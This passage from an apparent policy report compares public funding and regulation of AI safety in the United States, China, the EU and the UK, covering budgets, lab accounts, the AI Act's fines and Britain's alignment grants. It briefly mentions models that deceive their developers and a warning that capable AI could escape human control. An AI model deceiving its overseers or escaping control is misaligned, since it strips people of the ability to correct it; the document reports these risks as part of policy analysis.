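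Secrecy has some justification. A detailed account of how well a model can break into computer systems might help attackers, and a lab may be more open with testers who keep its results private. But published results let customers compare models, and a lab that performs badly can lose business. If only the government and the lab see the results, that commercial pressure disappears. If the NSA withholds them from the lab too, the test can't guide the lab's safety work.

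### Money for chips, compute and science

CAISI's budget is tiny beside federal spending on the growth of AI and the industries around it.

| Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Shared AI computing for researchers, 2026 | $30 million | Appropriated |
| Grants for retraining workers | About $50 million | Announced |
| Remotely programmable laboratories | $380 million | Announced |
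| Upgrades to the power grid | About $1.9 billion | Funding opportunity |
| AI in government-backed science | $5 billion | Pledged in July 2026 |
| Chip factories | About $39 billion | Provided by a 2022 law |

Ratios between the table's rows are misleading because it mixes annual budgets with multi-year totals, and a better grid serves homes as well as data centres. Still, the grid programme alone is 190 times CAISI's maximum appropriation for 2026, a gap too large for accounting differences to explain.

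The money for chip factories comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed three years before the Action Plan. The Act also created a tax credit for 25% of a company's investment in these factories, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. The main beneficiaries are chipmakers such as Intel, TSMC and Micron, none of which is a frontier lab. The Act restricts recipients' expansion of chip production in China and bars them from using the grants to buy back their own shares. It contains no condition on the safety of AI models.

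Such a condition would make little sense for most recipients, because a chipmaker can't test a model that a customer hasn't trained yet. It can build security features into its chips, and the House committee wants NIST to run grants for that purpose with CAISI's money. CHIPS research money is also connected to AI, but the Wilson Center describes it as funding the use of AI to design and manufacture chips.

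The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal computing programme, gives frontier labs no subsidy that the government could withhold to enforce safety conditions. It gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools that normally only large companies can afford. The programme has 28 private contributors and 13 federal agencies behind it. Much of its support comes from the private sector, so it moves some private resources to outside researchers, who may use them for safety work.

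Data centres on federal land could give the government more leverage. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a nuclear agency within the Department of Energy has chosen the company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply. The Wilson Center lists permits and reviews of safety and security among the remaining steps. These seem to concern the site rather than the models that customers would train there, and the audit mentions no requirement for model testing at this or any other federal site. The lease isn't final, so the government could still require model testing, much as Jensen and colleagues suggested for subsidised compute.

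The $5 billion for science goes towards using AI in government-backed research. It may bring frontier labs more business, but making their models safer is not its stated purpose. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 despite the pledge.

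### Grants for safety research

Federal grants for research on safe and reliable AI go mostly to universities. For example, the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme began in 2023 with support from the charity Open Philanthropy, and its first awards, worth about $11 million, went to university teams. Frontier labs may later use the methods these researchers develop without paying for them. A lab could then achieve the same level of safety for less money, or it could decide that the new methods make a larger safety project worthwhile.

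This research depends partly on the NSF's total budget. For 2027 the president asked Congress to cut that budget from $8.75 billion to about $3.96 billion and proposed spending a larger share of it on AI and quantum computing. The House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee about $8.83 billion. A larger share for AI wouldn't necessarily help safety research, because the NSF could spend it on making models more capable or on using them in other sciences.

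In June the House Science Committee also approved a bill under which the NSF would support training in building trustworthy AI systems. Such training would address a shortage of safety researchers more directly than further grants would.

CAISI has little money to give outside researchers. Even with a budget of $84 million, the split in IFP's plan would leave it only about $7 million a year for all contracts and grants, and about $6 million for compute. Frontier labs earn federal money by selling products to agencies, but neither CAISI's appropriations nor IFP's plan includes a subsidy for safety research inside the labs.

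### Whether public testing changes what labs spend

Public testing could lower a lab's own safety spending if the government does the work for free. Suppose a lab would spend $3 million a year testing for biological risks, and CAISI takes over $1 million of that work. If the lab cuts its own testing to $2 million, total testing stays the same, but public money has crowded out private spending. Suppose instead that CAISI runs a test the lab had not planned and finds a flaw that costs $2 million to fix. If the lab fixes it, its spending rises to $5 million, and the public test has crowded in safety investment.

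CAISI's testing can't be saving the labs much at present. If CAISI had spent its entire $15 million in 2026 on tests that five American labs would otherwise have bought, split equally among them, each lab would have saved $3 million. The true figure is probably much lower, since CAISI also works on standards and evaluates Chinese models. The three evaluations the Wilson Center cites are all of Chinese models, so they can't have replaced much testing at OpenAI or Anthropic.

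CAISI is also meant to do work that labs would find hard to buy. Government scientists know things about biological and nuclear weapons that companies can't legally obtain, and IFP expects CAISI to develop evaluations in these areas with the departments that employ those scientists. IFP's plan assigns few staff to general capability tests, because industry already does these well. This makes crowding out less likely, since the state would mostly add tests that labs would skip or could only do badly.

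The case for crowding in therefore depends more on information than on money. A single finding about how a model helps someone make a weapon could lead a lab to delay a release or rebuild its safeguards, at many times the cost of the test. CAISI's budget is a poor measure of how valuable such a finding would be, but it does limit how many models CAISI can examine and how thoroughly. A hurried test by a small team is more likely to miss problems that the lab's own staff also missed.

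A lab must also be willing to act on the test results. Neither the Action Plan nor CAISI's appropriation requires a lab to fix a flaw or delay a release, so a lab in a close race could accept a free test and change nothing. A very good result might lead managers to spend less on safety, on the grounds that the government had found nothing wrong.

At CAISI's present size, it is easier to argue that government testing has little effect on labs' total safety budgets than on their decisions about particular models. Limits on publishing test results make those decisions harder to study. If an unpublished test leads a lab to strengthen its safeguards, the public may see the extra safety work but not the government finding that caused it.

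## Public money for AI safety in China

American spending on AI safety is small, but CAISI's appropriation is public. China's new five-year plan contains much more about AI safety than the previous one, but its AI chapters give no spending figure for it. The accounts of two Chinese labs listed in Hong Kong don't show how much the state gave them for safety either. The government probably influences labs' safety spending more through the cost of complying with its rules than through grants.

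### The safety content of the two plans

The plan for 2021 to 2025 contained one brief reference to AI safety, a call for faster innovation in safety technology. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the new plan, finds safety and governance content in several parts of it. In EUCLERA's translation, the main commitments are in Chapter 14:

- to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment
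- to manage AI risks over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response
- to explore rules on who is liable for AI systems: developers, operators or users
- to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches

The language on monitoring and emergencies closely follows remarks that President Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025, which gives officials a reason to take it seriously. Other parts of the government also addressed AI safety when the plan appeared in March 2026. The premier's annual work report called for better AI governance for the first time. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The industry minister gave safety special emphasis and said that AI must remain under human control.

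The only specific AI risks in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. All three already happen and have victims who can complain. The plan's AI chapters don't mention models that help people build weapons or that deceive their developers. According to the newsletter, general mechanisms are sensible in a document that has to last five years, since nobody knows which risks will matter most in 2029. But someone still has to decide which risks to monitor, and a regulator that checks only for deepfakes could accurately report that it has a working monitoring system.

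The plan also commits the government to "exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the plan sets no date. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026) describes the plan's overall tone on AI as remarkably subdued. Even so, the section on general AI contains no safety task. It promises a system for evaluating what models can do, which could be used to test for dangerous capabilities or simply to rank products.

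Much of the plan's remaining material on AI risk concerns jobs and cybersecurity. It includes promises to monitor AI's effects on the labour market, help firms keep workers and retrain people who lose their jobs. In the DigiChina forum, Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts points to new security assessments for cloud computing and the first requirements for backup and disaster recovery systems in a five-year plan. Retraining isn't safety investment in either the narrow or the broad sense, and cloud security counts only in the broad sense. A large Chinese budget for "AI risk" could therefore fund very little alignment research.

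### From the plan to the lab

A promise in the plan affects a lab's spending only when someone turns it into a rule, a payment or a condition. At most of the steps between the plan and the lab, growth has a numerical target or a source of funding, but safety has neither.

| Step | Growth and adoption | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | Adoption percentages, digital share of GDP | Tasks in the text, no AI safety indicator |
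| Planning agency | Forecast of 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output | A promised framework |
| Local governments | Digitalisation targets and performance indicators | No national AI safety figure to divide among regions |
| Public compute | State purchases and leasing, lower costs for small firms | No safety condition in the plan's section on compute |
| Banks | Some aim to lend about 30% more to innovative firms | The goal counts loans, whatever the borrower's safety work |
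| Tax | A larger deduction for research | The same deduction for safety and capability research |

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati calls the adoption percentages in the growth column aspirational and treats them as signals of where officials and firms should direct their efforts. Ministries and provinces turn them into more detailed plans. The national plan's AI chapters specify no funding amount for adoption or safety, so safety isn't an exception.

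The difference grows as lower levels of government carry out the plan. A province can copy a national adoption percentage into its own plan. To set a safety target, such as a number of models tested for dangerous capabilities, it would have to invent the measure. Arcesati describes local governments that are joining the AI+ campaign even though they are short of cash. They seem unlikely to pay for a goal that nobody has asked them to report on.

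The largest sums reported go to chips. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. Frontier labs benefit if chips become cheaper or easier to get, and they can use the chips for any purpose. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the safety tax.

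The tax deduction has a similar effect. Suppose a profitable lab spends 100 million yuan on research and may deduct another 100 million from its taxable profit. At a tax rate of 15%, the extra deduction saves it 15 million yuan, whether the research is on alignment or on a more powerful model. Both kinds of research become cheaper by the same proportion, so the lab has no new reason to prefer safety.

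State projects and investment funds could in principle come with safety conditions. The plan promises companies a larger part in national research projects and calls for state venture funds to do more. But Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the DigiChina forum that it also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend project money. That freedom would help a lab that already wanted to study safety, but it would leave ministries less able to make a reluctant lab do so.

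### Public research on safety

Some state money goes to safety research outside the companies. The National Natural Science Foundation mainly supports academics, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees national research programmes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds its own models and studies their risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions formed in 2025, acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

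The plan's AI chapters don't name any of these four bodies or give them a safety budget. Adding up their budgets would not measure public spending on AI safety, because Shanghai AI Laboratory also does capability research, the association's members have their own budgets, and a foundation grant may pay for work at an institute whose spending is already counted. Searching project titles for *anquan*, which means both safety and security, would return network defence projects as well as alignment research.

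This research can affect a frontier lab without appearing in its accounts. As with public research and testing in the United States, it could replace some of the lab's own safety work or prompt the lab to do more. Telling these effects apart would require knowing what the lab spent on dangerous-capability tests before and after a public institute published a method for them.

### Grants in the accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

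Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and now publish audited accounts. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology. The figures below come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan | $79 million |
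| Research spending | 3,180 million yuan | $253 million |
| Increase in research spending | 45% | 34% |
| Other income | 14.8 million yuan | $40.4 million, mostly investment gains and interest |
| Government grants | Not shown separately | Deducted from the expenses they cover |

Government grants recorded as other income equalled at most 0.5% of Zhipu's research spending in 2025, down from 0.9% in 2024. Zhipu may have received more grants that it recorded as deferred income, which rose from 34.8 million to 180.1 million yuan without explanation. Companies often use this heading for grants they have received but not yet earned by doing the work.

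If the whole increase and all the other income came from grants, the total would be about 160 million yuan, or 5% of research spending. That is a generous estimate of the visible grants, but it could miss other state help. Subsidised compute might appear only as a smaller supplier bill, and money from a state investment fund would appear as new capital.

MiniMax subtracts any government grants for research from the research spending it reports. If it spent $10 million on a project and a city government paid $2 million of that, its accounts would show $8 million of research spending. Its listing document, which covers 2022 to September 2025, has no line for grants under other income, but the company could still have received some.

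MiniMax's method has one advantage for studying crowding out, because its research figure excludes the government's share and so is closer to what the lab spent from its own resources. But a researcher would also need to know the size of the grants and how much of the research was on safety. Both companies' income statements report research as a single amount.

Tax relief is easier to see, although it hasn't yet saved MiniMax any cash. Two of its Chinese subsidiaries have the high-technology certificate that lowers their tax rate to 15%. Some manufacturers relabeled office costs as research to get the same tax break, but MiniMax has little reason to do so. The certificate now requires research spending of 3% to 5% of sales, and MiniMax as a group spends more than three times its revenue on research.

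The 2025 tax note values MiniMax's extra research deduction at $9.9 million, about 4% of its research spending. MiniMax made a loss and owed no tax, so the deduction only adds to the losses it can set against future profits. Many of those losses will expire by 2035 if the company doesn't earn enough to use them.

Investors provide far more money than any grant visible in these accounts. Zhipu's listing raised about HK$5 billion, or 4.5 billion yuan, before costs. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that the company planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research on general-purpose models and around 10% on its platform for selling access to them. The rest was for partnerships, investments and general expenses. Liao (2025) reports in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* that MiniMax expected about HK$3.8 billion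 after costs and planned to spend around 90% of it on research. Zhipu's plan doesn't list safety as a separate category, though the company could pay for it from the research money.

Bank credit is also larger than the visible grants. At the end of 2025, Zhipu had 5.2 billion yuan of unused credit, more than its annual research spending, and its borrowing had grown from 137 million to 689 million yuan. This fits Paul Triolo's observation that Chinese banks are lending more to technology firms. Zhipu had this credit before the five-year plan was adopted, so it doesn't show that the plan caused the lending. Loans must be repaid with interest, so they put more pressure on a lab to earn revenue than grants do.

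These accounts give some support to the view that national plans have little effect on labs' safety budgets, at least through grants. A grant worth 5% of research spending could still double a small safety team if the government reserved it for safety, but the figures don't show that it did.

### Rules that labs pay to follow

Labs pay for registration and security assessment themselves. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register its algorithm if the service is open to the public in China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, runs the system. The rules don't cover a model that a lab hasn't offered to the public in China, so a lab could discover or create a dangerous capability internally before the rules applied.

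A 2024 technical standard for the assessment listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates official values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

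Neither lab's income statement lists the cost of this work separately. *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, an article on the small news site The Biggish, lists content assessments, filters and domestic data storage among the requirements for Chinese AI platforms. Zhipu names increasingly strict regulation as one of its main business risks. Compliance spending counts as safety investment under the broad definition, but little of it pays for alignment or dangerous-capability research.

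Compliance work and research on severe risks overlap. A lab that has trained a model to refuse political questions can use similar methods to make it refuse requests for help with a weapon. But the two can compete for staff. Suppose a lab has 20 people working on safety, and the rules create work for 12. If it hires 12 more, the rules have increased safety investment in the broad sense. If it reassigns 12 of the original 20, only eight remain for everything else, and research on severe risks may shrink while the lab's compliance record improves.

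Responsibility for monitoring a model after its release is harder to assign. Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from models installed on customers' own computers or private clouds, where a developer usually can't see every conversation. It also releases models that anyone can download. Monitoring a system throughout its life would therefore depend on customers as well as the lab, which makes the plan's unfinished liability rules important. If customers were liable for harm, they might pay for monitoring themselves or demand a safer model. If only the developer were liable, it might prefer to keep its models on its own servers.

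MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China, so Chinese rules for public services apply to only part of its business. This split could help researchers measure the rules' effects. If MiniMax monitored its Chinese products more closely than similar products abroad, Chinese regulation would be a plausible reason, although foreign rules and customers would also influence the difference.

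Under the plan, the timing of regulation for new technologies may depend more on events. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that the plan endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. Zhang sees a similarly tolerant approach in China's treatment of generative AI.

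Regulating risks only after they become visible can spare labs from paying for precautions against harms that never occur, and the fear of a sudden crackdown may encourage them to prevent scandals. This approach works much less well if the first visible sign of a risk is a catastrophe, because a lab that expects no rule before then has little regulatory reason to study the danger now.

### Less compute to divide

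Chinese labs may soon have less compute to divide between safety and other work. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had used data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips they couldn't import. The rule doesn't ban all such use, so its effect depends on how many licences the US government grants.

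Both listed labs depend on rented compute. Zhipu cut its capital spending by 84% in 2025, mainly because it bought more computing services instead of leasing equipment. It reported that demand for its models had exceeded its computing capacity since February 2026, even after it raised prices. How much the rule hurts either lab depends on how much of its rented capacity is abroad and uses restricted chips.

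According to its listing document, MiniMax spent about $142 million on cloud services for training and $38 million on serving customers in the first nine months of 2025, a split of 79% to 21%. The training figure includes experiments and large-scale evaluation, so it probably also includes any compute for safety research. In Gan's model of one lab's compute, when capability research takes more than 64% of the total, it is the better source of extra compute for safety. MiniMax may well be above that level, though spending is only an approximate measure of compute.

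Suppose a lab splits its compute as in Gan's model, with 50 units for capability research, five for safety and 45 for customers, and then loses 20 units. If it cuts everything equally, safety falls to four units but keeps its 5% share. In Gan's model, that would delay dangerous capabilities without slowing safety learning. If the lab instead tried to protect its other work by ending safety research, it would cover only a quarter of the loss and would still have to slow its capability research or give customers less compute.

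A lab that fears falling behind might cut safety work anyway, or shorten its tests to release a model sooner. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. A longer gap would leave more time for testing, but Moonshot wouldn't have to use it that way.

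Labs can also adapt to other chips. Zhipu describes extensive work to make its GLM-5 model run efficiently on Chinese hardware, which takes skilled engineers as well as money. The government is trying to get more out of existing machines. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China notes in the DigiChina forum that the plan continues a national network for sending work to underused data centres. American policy sometimes loosens the supply of chips. Arcesati describes an earlier decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to vetted customers in China.

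### A safety duty without a clear owner

The plan can be read as making AI safety an official duty. Xi's language now appears in a document that local governments must follow, and under the planning law, superiors judge officials partly on how they carry out the plan. The registration system already has a regulator and can reach every lab that serves the Chinese public. Legislators have also added AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law. On this view, numerical targets and budgets may come later, much as sulphur dioxide was a known problem for years before officials' careers depended on reducing it.

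The other reading is that the plan mainly rewards adoption, while no one in particular is responsible for severe risks. Some proposals from political advisers in March 2026 lend this reading some support. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for an AI emergency system shared by several government departments, with regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that increasingly capable AI could escape human control. Their proposals suggest that experienced insiders consider the present arrangements inadequate, though they don't prove that no ministry is preparing for such events.

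The first reading is more convincing for deepfakes, illegal content and misuse of personal data, where a regulator can demand a test and refuse to approve a service that fails. The second is more convincing for biological weapons and loss of control. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, discusses both dangers but doesn't oblige labs to pay for research on them. A binding law could, but the newsletter's analysis of the plan found no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

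## Public money for AI safety in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union, like China, relies mainly on law to get frontier labs to spend on safety. The United Kingdom has no comparable law for frontier models. Its government funds research and testing, and some labs contribute money and compute. Neither the EU nor the UK gives frontier labs much money for their own safety work, and few of those labs have their headquarters in Europe.

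### European spending by purpose

Most of the EU's AI money goes to computing, research and adoption. Besides the AI Continent Action Plan, the main sources are two European Commission strategies from October 2025. The *Apply AI Strategy* covers industry and public services, and *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* covers research.

| Purpose | Amount | Period or status |
|---|---|---|
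| Gigafactories | €20 billion | Public and private money the Commission hopes to raise |
| Supercomputers and smaller "AI Factories" | €10 billion | 2021–2027 |
| AI research under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | €1.6 billion | 2025 |
| The same research after a planned doubling | Over €3 billion a year | By 2028 |
| Adoption in industry and public services | About €1 billion | Apply AI Strategy |
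| Generative AI for particular sectors | About €700 million | 2024–2027 |
| Computing power for researchers | €600 million | AI in Science Strategy |
| Pilot of RAISE, a virtual AI research institute | €108 million | 2026–2027 |

Horizon Europe provides part of the money in several rows, so adding the rows up would count some money twice. None of the amounts is specifically for safety.

Horizon Europe spent €6.4 billion on AI from 2021 to 2024, an average of €1.6 billion a year, and its 2025 spending was no higher. ERA Portal Austria (2025) gives the new goal as more than €3 billion a year. The Commission has promised only to "seek" this increase, which depends heavily on the next long-term EU budget, starting in 2028. Doubling AI spending would double funding for safety research only if safety kept the same share, and the Commission has not set a share for safety.

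Each gigafactory would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with at most 25,000 in the best AI Factory machines. The European Commission wants them used to train models that are steps toward AGI. It lists budget, location, computing performance and sustainability as topics for its planned talks with bidders, but not model safety. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* still described the gigafactories as "coming soon" a year after the plan, so they can hardly have changed any lab's spending by then.

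The annex to the Apply AI Strategy lists about 70 actions, such as cancer screening centres, farming software and self-driving cars. Only two come under the heading of trust, and both are guidelines on applying the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. A few others concern responsible use, including guidance on using AI to monitor the side effects of medicines.

The project closest to frontier AI is a competition for free computing time. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model must outperform leading systems on a range of tasks and be openly available. The announcement contains no requirement for safety testing. The Italian company Domyn leads the winning group,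 according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

The AI Act could impose the safety conditions that the announcement lacks. Under the Act, a general-purpose model presumptively poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppose the shared supercomputers have the equivalent of 60,000 modern AI chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. The winner's 2.5% would then be 1,500 chips, and over a year they would complete

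1,500 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25

calculations. If the consortium used more than about half of that for the model's training, the model would cross the threshold.

### How much of the money is for safety

Several EU research calls combine safety with other aims. CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes a 2027 call to train a frontier model with "highest-level performance" while saving energy and strengthening safety. A research group could spend 5% or 50% of its grant on safety and still fit that description. A related 2027 call from the European Commission is for ways to scale up high-performance models. The share for safety is similarly unclear in RAISE, whose basic research is meant to advance "core AI capabilities, in particular safe and secure frontier AI".

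The word "trustworthy" is even less precise. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) reports a €221.8 million call for trustworthy AI services and other technology, including robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds.

Safety's share therefore depends on the definition. Here are three possible measures, using Horizon Europe's €1.6 billion a year for AI as a yardstick:

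| What counts as safety | Amount | Relative to €1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the AI Office's safety unit | €6–12 million a year | 0.4–0.8% |
| The whole RAISE pilot | €54 million a year | 3.4% |
| The whole "trustworthy AI" call | €222 million | 14% |

The staff figure assumes 40 people at €150,000 to €300,000 each, including overheads, and this money doesn't come from Horizon Europe. The other two rows greatly overstate spending on safety in the narrow sense because both include a lot of other research. In a clearer case of safety spending, the AI Office issued a 2025 tender offering about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangers such as weapons development and loss of control.

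These figures could also miss some safety research, such as a university team's work on controlling AI systems under a science grant without "safety" in its title. National governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, so the EU's own budget is a poor guide to the total.

### What the AI Act makes labs pay for

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A company whose model poses systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The testing falls within the narrow definition of safety investment, and much of the rest is security or compliance.

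A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary and makes it easier to show compliance, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

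For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Suppose the lab could save €50 million by skipping tests that the law requires. If it sees a 5% chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss is €30 million, so the fine alone doesn't make the tests worthwhile. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is €60 million, and the tests cost less than skipping them. A few more inspectors could therefore lead a lab to spend far more on safety than the inspectors cost, if they make detection noticeably more likely. The Commission's power to order changes to a model may matter more than the fine if a lab fears losing sales.

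The EU AI Office still has few inspectors. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in its safety unit. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

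The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts on the enforcement team in 2027, but the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them for budget reasons. If all 40 went to the safety unit, the unit would have about half the staff that Pour Demain recommends. Recruitment is an obstacle as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 the office still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. It did attract technical staff from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute, but hiring from the institute moves public testers from one government to another without increasing their total number.

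How much safety spending the law adds depends on what labs would have done anyway. Several signatories already tested their models for dangerous capabilities and had published safety policies before the code existed, so their immediate costs may be mostly paperwork and legal advice. A lab that had done little testing would have to spend more. The law could also stop a careful lab from cutting its tests when competition intensified, but this would be hard to see in a budget, which would show only that spending had not fallen.

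The Act can have effects beyond Europe. A lab that trains one model for all its markets can't easily make only the European version safer, so tests it runs for the Commission may protect users elsewhere. The lab could instead delay a model's European release or skip it. Either choice would slow European adoption, which gives the Commission a reason to keep compliance costs low.

### Simplification and competitiveness

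The Commission began looking for ways to ease compliance with the AI Act as part of its growth plan. The consultation that accompanied the AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 asked where uncertainty about the Act was holding back the development and adoption of AI. In October, the Commission reported that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to implementing the Act and were slowing AI adoption.

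In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to Lawfare, the length of the delay would depend on when technical standards and assessment bodies were ready. Unfinished standards are a practical reason for delay, since companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing exactly how.

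The package was also explicitly meant to support competitiveness. PubAffairs Bruxelles says the AI part does this by giving businesses legal certainty and cutting their compliance costs. This evidence connects a national or regional AI plan to weaker safety requirements more directly than most of the evidence from the United States or China, although it doesn't show how much less any company spent.

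The delay doesn't affect the duties of general-purpose model providers or the Commission's power to enforce them. It mainly helps companies that build or use high-risk applications, and these companies may be customers of frontier labs. Based on Tsoy's model, customers who face fewer fines may have less reason to pay for safer AI. The delay could therefore weaken demand for AI models that avoid everyday failures, such as unfair hiring advice.

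A provisional deal on the omnibus in May 2026 also widened the AI Office's role. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI* explains that the office would supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. For example, one regulator could examine both OpenAI's model and an application OpenAI builds on it. However, the safety unit's small staff would have more to inspect.

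In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it foresaw no agreement. The law would have made it easier for victims to sue. Without it, labs and their customers face less legal pressure to prevent accidents, although national laws and the EU's revised product liability rules still apply.

### Britain's testing institute and research fund

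The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth plan published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. It called for a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030, special zones for data centres and wider use of AI in government. It also recommended that the government support and expand its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government later committed £1 billion to the increase in computing.

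AISI had about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year in 2025, nearly six times what CAISI had in 2026. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It also gets priority access to leading models, though no British law requires labs to provide it. The institute can tell a lab about a flaw it finds, but it can't order the lab to fix it.

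The budget doesn't show the safety work that labs lose when AISI hires their researchers. If an experienced safety researcher leaves DeepMind for AISI, AISI can do more safety work, but DeepMind does less, at least until it finds a replacement. The move may still be worthwhile, because someone at AISI can test models from several labs.

AISI's Alignment Project pays for research outside the labs. In its first round it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Some researchers can also get cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and advice from AISI's alignment team. Unlike most of the EU's research calls, the project funds only work that fits the narrow definition of safety investment.

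The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, charities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The fund started with £15 million in July 2025, so OpenAI supplied almost half of the increase since then. The government's headline figures combine Microsoft's support with that of other backers.

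These contributions are the most direct sign of crowding in from any of the public programmes in the United States, China or Europe, because labs put their own resources into a safety fund that a government created. But they don't prove that total safety spending rose by the same amount. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's $7.5 million grant as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside frontier labs. OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had already launched a $10 million grant programme for outside alignment research in 2023.

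If OpenAI would have given $5 million to outside researchers without the British fund, the fund raised private safety spending by only $2.5 million. If the money came out of OpenAI's internal safety budget, the fund didn't raise private safety spending at all, although independent researchers still gained. The effect may have been larger because AISI made giving easier. A lab that joined didn't have to set up its own programme or choose dozens of projects, and a public fund gives the research more independence than a company's own grants would.

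Compute contributions are harder to value. Credits with a list price of £1 million might cost a lab £300,000 to provide if it has spare chips, or more than £1 million in lost sales if customers are waiting. In either case, the credits may be worth more than their cost to the lab for a university team that could not otherwise afford the experiments.

The fund may not have a lasting effect on labs' budgets. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A lab can make a one-off contribution more easily than it can permanently expand its safety staff.

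### Legal duties compared with public research

The two approaches add different kinds of safety work:

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Legal duties for labs | Public testing and research grants |
| Who pays for most of the work | Labs | Taxpayers, with help from labs and charities |
| Power over a lab | Can order changes and impose fines | Depends on the lab's cooperation |
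| Specialist staff | Over 40 in the safety unit | Over 100 technical staff |
| Work most likely to increase | Testing, security and documentation | Alignment research and independent testing |

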